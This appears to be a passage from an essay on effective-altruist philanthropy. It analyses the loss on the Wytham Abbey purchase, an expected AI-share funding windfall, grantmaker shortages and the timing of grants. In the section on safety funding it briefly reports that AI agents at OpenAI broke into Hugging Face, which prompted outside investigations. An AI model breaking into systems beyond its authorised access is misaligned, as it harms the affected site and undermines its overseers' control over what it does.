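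Claire Zabel, who investigated the Wytham Abbey grant for Open Philanthropy, explained her reasoning in *Why did CEA buy Wytham Abbey?*, a forum thread that began after the purchase became controversial. When Open Philanthropy committed the money in November 2021, she and her colleagues thought the field had more money than good ways to spend it, and they were experimenting with saying yes by default to projects that were ready to go. In a survey of about 200 people interested in the long-term future, many said that events had strongly influenced them. Open Philanthropy's grantees ran dozens of events a year and often paid $30,000 to $100,000 for a venue. A permanent venue might save money and a lot of organising.

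Open Philanthropy also expected to recover most of the price by selling the house if the project disappointed, so it modelled the cost as a few million dollars. Zabel's doubts about the plan included whether refurbishment would cost more than forecast and whether everyone was moving too fast.

The estimate was reasonable if the house kept its value. A reader of *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* mentioned a rule of thumb that owning a property costs about 5% of its value a year. For the Abbey, that would be £750,000 a year, or £37,500 per event if it hosted 20 a year, within the range grantees were already paying. Someone involved before the purchase had calculated that buying would, at best, save a moderate amount and, at worst, cost slightly more than renting.

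But the house lost value. Effective Ventures completed the sale in November 2025 for £5.95 million, according to the charity's accounts as reported in Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026). The loss on the building alone was about £9 million, or $12 million at the exchange rate when the grant was made. If the charity spent the whole grant, the project cost about $15 million after the sale, enough to pay for 150 events at the most expensive venues or 500 at the cheapest. The Abbey operated for about two years, so it would have needed to host roughly three events a fortnight to match the cost per event of even the most expensive venues. To justify its cost, it had to make events much better or cause many that would not otherwise have happened.

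Critics had compared the purchase with the budgets of small organisations. *Is it time for EVF to sell Wytham Abbey?* calculated that £15 million could fund one residential centre for researchers for 50 to 100 years. The comparison was unfair at the time, because most of the money was supposed to come back. The actual loss could have funded the same centre for 30 to 60 years.

### Which mistake was it?

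Berger attributes the reversal to a higher funding bar. FTX's commitments had made money look plentiful, and after FTX collapsed the grant would no longer have qualified. He doesn't think that alone is a big problem, because if all of a funder's old grants still look good after its expected funding halves, it was probably spending too cautiously before. He is right, but the higher bar doesn't excuse overestimating the building's resale value, which was a mistake regardless of the bar.

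Max Daniel, who evaluated the project for Open Philanthropy before it withdrew, considered how much money the Abbey saved on other venues, how many extra events it caused, and whether it made events better. He found that these benefits didn't justify the running costs at the new bar, but would comfortably have justified them at the old one. He considered the money tied up in the house separately, so his finding supports Berger's explanation for why Open Philanthropy stopped paying the running costs, but doesn't show that buying the house had been a good idea.

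Bad publicity can affect a decision like this one even if the estimate doesn't include it. Oliver Habryka suspected that Open Philanthropy wanted to sell the house because it was embarrassing, and he objected that it might stand empty for years. Daniel replied that publicity was among the ten most important considerations but not the top three. But Daniel also expected leaders to examine a favourable recommendation more closely than usual and to be more likely to reject it, and admitted that this probably reduced the time spent looking for ways to save the project.

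Zabel's team recommended the grant, and Berger, then co-chief executive, chose not to object because he saw little risk to Open Philanthropy. He later regretted this. He had not foreseen that people would mock the house as an "effective altruist castle", or that this would hurt many uninvolved people. Zabel also regretted thinking mostly about how the grant would reflect on Open Philanthropy, but she still thought a funder should rarely reject a good grant over appearances, because it is hard to know where to stop.

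Zabel was also on the board of the charity that received the grant. One reader was astonished that she had investigated the grant. Another answered that she represented the funder on the board and had nothing personal to gain, so her knowledge of the charity was an advantage. Both points are fair, but adding a second investigator with no seat on the board would have been an easy safeguard for a £17 million grant, even when staff were scarce.

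### The next windfall

Funders now expect a far larger influx from people who own shares in AI companies. In September, Berger told Smith that it could reach about $40 billion a year. The figure relies on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Giving away 10% of that each year comes to $37 billion. Fortune (2026) cites a lower figure of roughly $300 billion, or $30 billion a year at the same rate. For comparison, Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025.

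Both listings were still plans when Berger spoke. Share prices could fall before employees can sell, and people may give more slowly than the model assumes. No one knows how much of the money would go to AI safety or biosecurity. If even 5% did, that would be $2 billion a year, twice what Coefficient expects to give to AI work from Good Ventures in 2026.

Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) notes that the movement is still dealing with the effects of Bankman-Fried's collapse. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* describes technology companies' record of handling windfalls as mixed. The situation differs from 2022 in an important way, because Anthropic and OpenAI sell products that people use and nobody has accused them of stealing customers' deposits. But a funder could still repeat Open Philanthropy's mistake of relying on a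 forecast of other people's money. Coefficient has already halved its bar for global health, partly because it expects more money.

Funding for AI safety is growing quickly even before the listings. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives these rough estimates, which cover only AI safety money and staff.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff | Expected giving per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
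| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn | 70 | $14m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | 13 | $27m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | 2 | $125m |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m | 8 | $13m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | 8 | $4m |

Adding the smaller funders brings the total to about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, although this double-counts some money that one funder gives to another.

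Berger's rule gives a rough estimate of how far the bar could fall. In 2024 he estimated that the number of catastrophic risk projects worth funding had been growing by about 50% a year. If *k* grew by half while *S* more than tripled, the next dollar would do a little under half as much good as a year earlier. But his growth estimate is two years old, and he thought growth might be slowing. Rapid progress in AI may also have made the remaining projects more valuable.

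A funder could lower its bar to accept projects half as good as before and still examine each one carefully. In practice, funders seem to be both lowering the bar and checking less. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient, wrote in June that investigations of AI safety grants were becoming less rigorous than a year earlier, though this was only a personal impression.

### Is there a shortage of grantmakers?

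Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work. If they direct $1.8 billion this year, each is responsible for an average of $30 million to $60 million. Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, expects a new recruit at Coefficient to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At $100 million, someone who works 1,600 hours a year would give away over $60,000 an hour. The Future Fund's four employees gave away money at about that rate per person in early 2022, though regrantors chose some of the grants.

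According to Muehlhauser, each unfilled job usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. Coefficient has been spending more staff time finding gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, and it closed one of its open requests for proposals to make time for this. The staff shortage has therefore already made it harder for some people it doesn't know to apply.

Marcus Abramovitch, who makes grants through Manifund, doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. Abramovitch guessed that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and 50 made grants, or only 28 people per grantmaker, and noted that many of those people work for companies or governments and don't need grants. Abramovitch suggested that some grantmakers might do research instead. A Coefficient employee replied that the relevant number is how many people would work on AI safety if somebody funded them,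 and that grantmakers help bring them in.

Another commenter, Aaron Scher, pointed out that this argument for hiring depends on grantmakers being good at finding founders and creating organisations. If a field has plenty of money but few strong applicants, more people to read applications won't help much. Muehlhauser says Coefficient has had strong success with finding founders and creating organisations, but doesn't say how many attempts failed. Knowing that would help settle the disagreement more than knowing how many grantmakers there are.

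Some readers thought Coefficient was causing its own staff shortage. It received over 1,500 applications for the jobs Muehlhauser advertised. He said it often ends a hiring round with too few people above its standard, which it keeps high partly because managers are busy too. Suppose a slightly weaker recruit would choose grants that do 20% less good. If the money would otherwise sit idle, and waiting a year would reduce the good it does by more than 20%, Coefficient should hire the recruit, unless supervising them would take too much of a senior colleague's time. One suggestion was to give more people small budgets, as the Future Fund did in its regranting trial, and promote those who choose well. This would show more about their judgement than another interview.

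An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that new donors don't need new institutions, since 1.8 million American non-profits already put about $600 billion a year to use. That is a good answer for a donor who wants to support clinics or food banks, but it doesn't solve the problem in biosecurity or AI safety, because very few of those non-profits could stockpile respirators or test an AI model for dangerous behaviour.

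### Safety funding and AI share prices

In July, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One of them, Redwood Research, had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth.

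Most of Coefficient's money has come from a Facebook fortune, so Redwood is not the best example. Future grants may fit Stan's description better. If donors hold $10 billion in AI shares and give away 10% a year, halving the share price would cut their giving from $1 billion to $500 million. The next dollar would then do more good, as it did after FTX collapsed, but organisations that had hired staff in the good years would have to lay them off. Open Philanthropy had a milder version of this problem when Meta shares fell in 2022, and Dustin Moskovitz has been gradually selling his Meta shares.

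The link could sometimes help, because if AI shares rise as the technology advances quickly, safety groups will have more money as the danger grows. But a serious accident could ruin the share price when safety work is most urgent. Donors can reduce this risk by selling some of their shares early, and grantees can reduce it by finding donors whose money comes from other industries. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS that more than $200 million of what Coefficient directed in 2025 came from people other than her and Moskovitz. To judge whether that money reduces the risk, outsiders would need to know how many of the new donors also depend on AI shares.

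A donor's shares can also affect which projects look attractive. Suppose a donor has $1 billion in AI shares to give away, and a campaign for stricter regulation asks for $5 million. If the grant has a 1% chance of producing a law that cuts the value of the shares by 20%, it reduces the donor's future giving by an expected $2 million. The campaign effectively costs $7 million, while a technical project with the same budget costs only $5 million. A fair-minded donor might still fund the campaign, but a donor who wanted to refuse could cite the extra $2 million. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the whole movement has become too close to AI companies. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". The most convincing evidence for this would be large grants for work that Anthropic opposes.

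### Spend it now or wait?

The best argument for speed is that some grants will soon be worthless. Muehlhauser reports that many employees of leading AI companies increasingly expect AI to take over all AI research and development within a year or two. As with the Resolution grant, a longer investigation has to improve the grant enough to make up for the delay. If there is a 50% chance that a grant made next year will come too late, the extra investigation has to make the grant twice as good to justify waiting, and few investigations do that.

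By the same calculation, waiting is often better in biosecurity. The estimated 50% chance of a pandemic as bad as COVID within 25 years is less than 3% a year. A funder who could buy respirators for 10% less by waiting a year should probably wait, unless AI is making the risk rise quickly.

Delays can also add up unnoticed. Open Philanthropy began considering work on lead poisoning in 2019 and received a favourable report in 2021, but did not give the problem its own budget until 2023. Berger thought each decision to wait had seemed reasonable, but that together they were a mistake. He thought Open Philanthropy should have made the most promising grants while it continued to investigate, even if it had to cut back later.

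The case for waiting is strongest when a field can't yet absorb the money. If funding triples in a year but the number of good projects grows by only half, spreading the increase over several years will let the last dollar do more good. Grant officers can use the time to learn which new organisations do good work. This was roughly Berger's plan in 2024, when Open Philanthropy aimed to double its spending on catastrophic risks over a few years, but only if it could do so without lowering its bar for grants.

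A funder can quickly approve a year's salary for a researcher with a competing job offer, because the sum is small and the offer will expire, and still take longer over larger grants. A building, or a new institute with hundreds of staff, is much harder to undo. Before paying for one, the funder should ask how much it would recover if it had to stop in two years, and whether the grant would still meet its standard if the field had half as much money. Open Philanthropy did consider the resale of Wytham Abbey, but it modelled a loss of a few million dollars and the actual loss was around $12 million. A surveyor's estimate of the house's sale price in a bad market would have cost very little by comparison.
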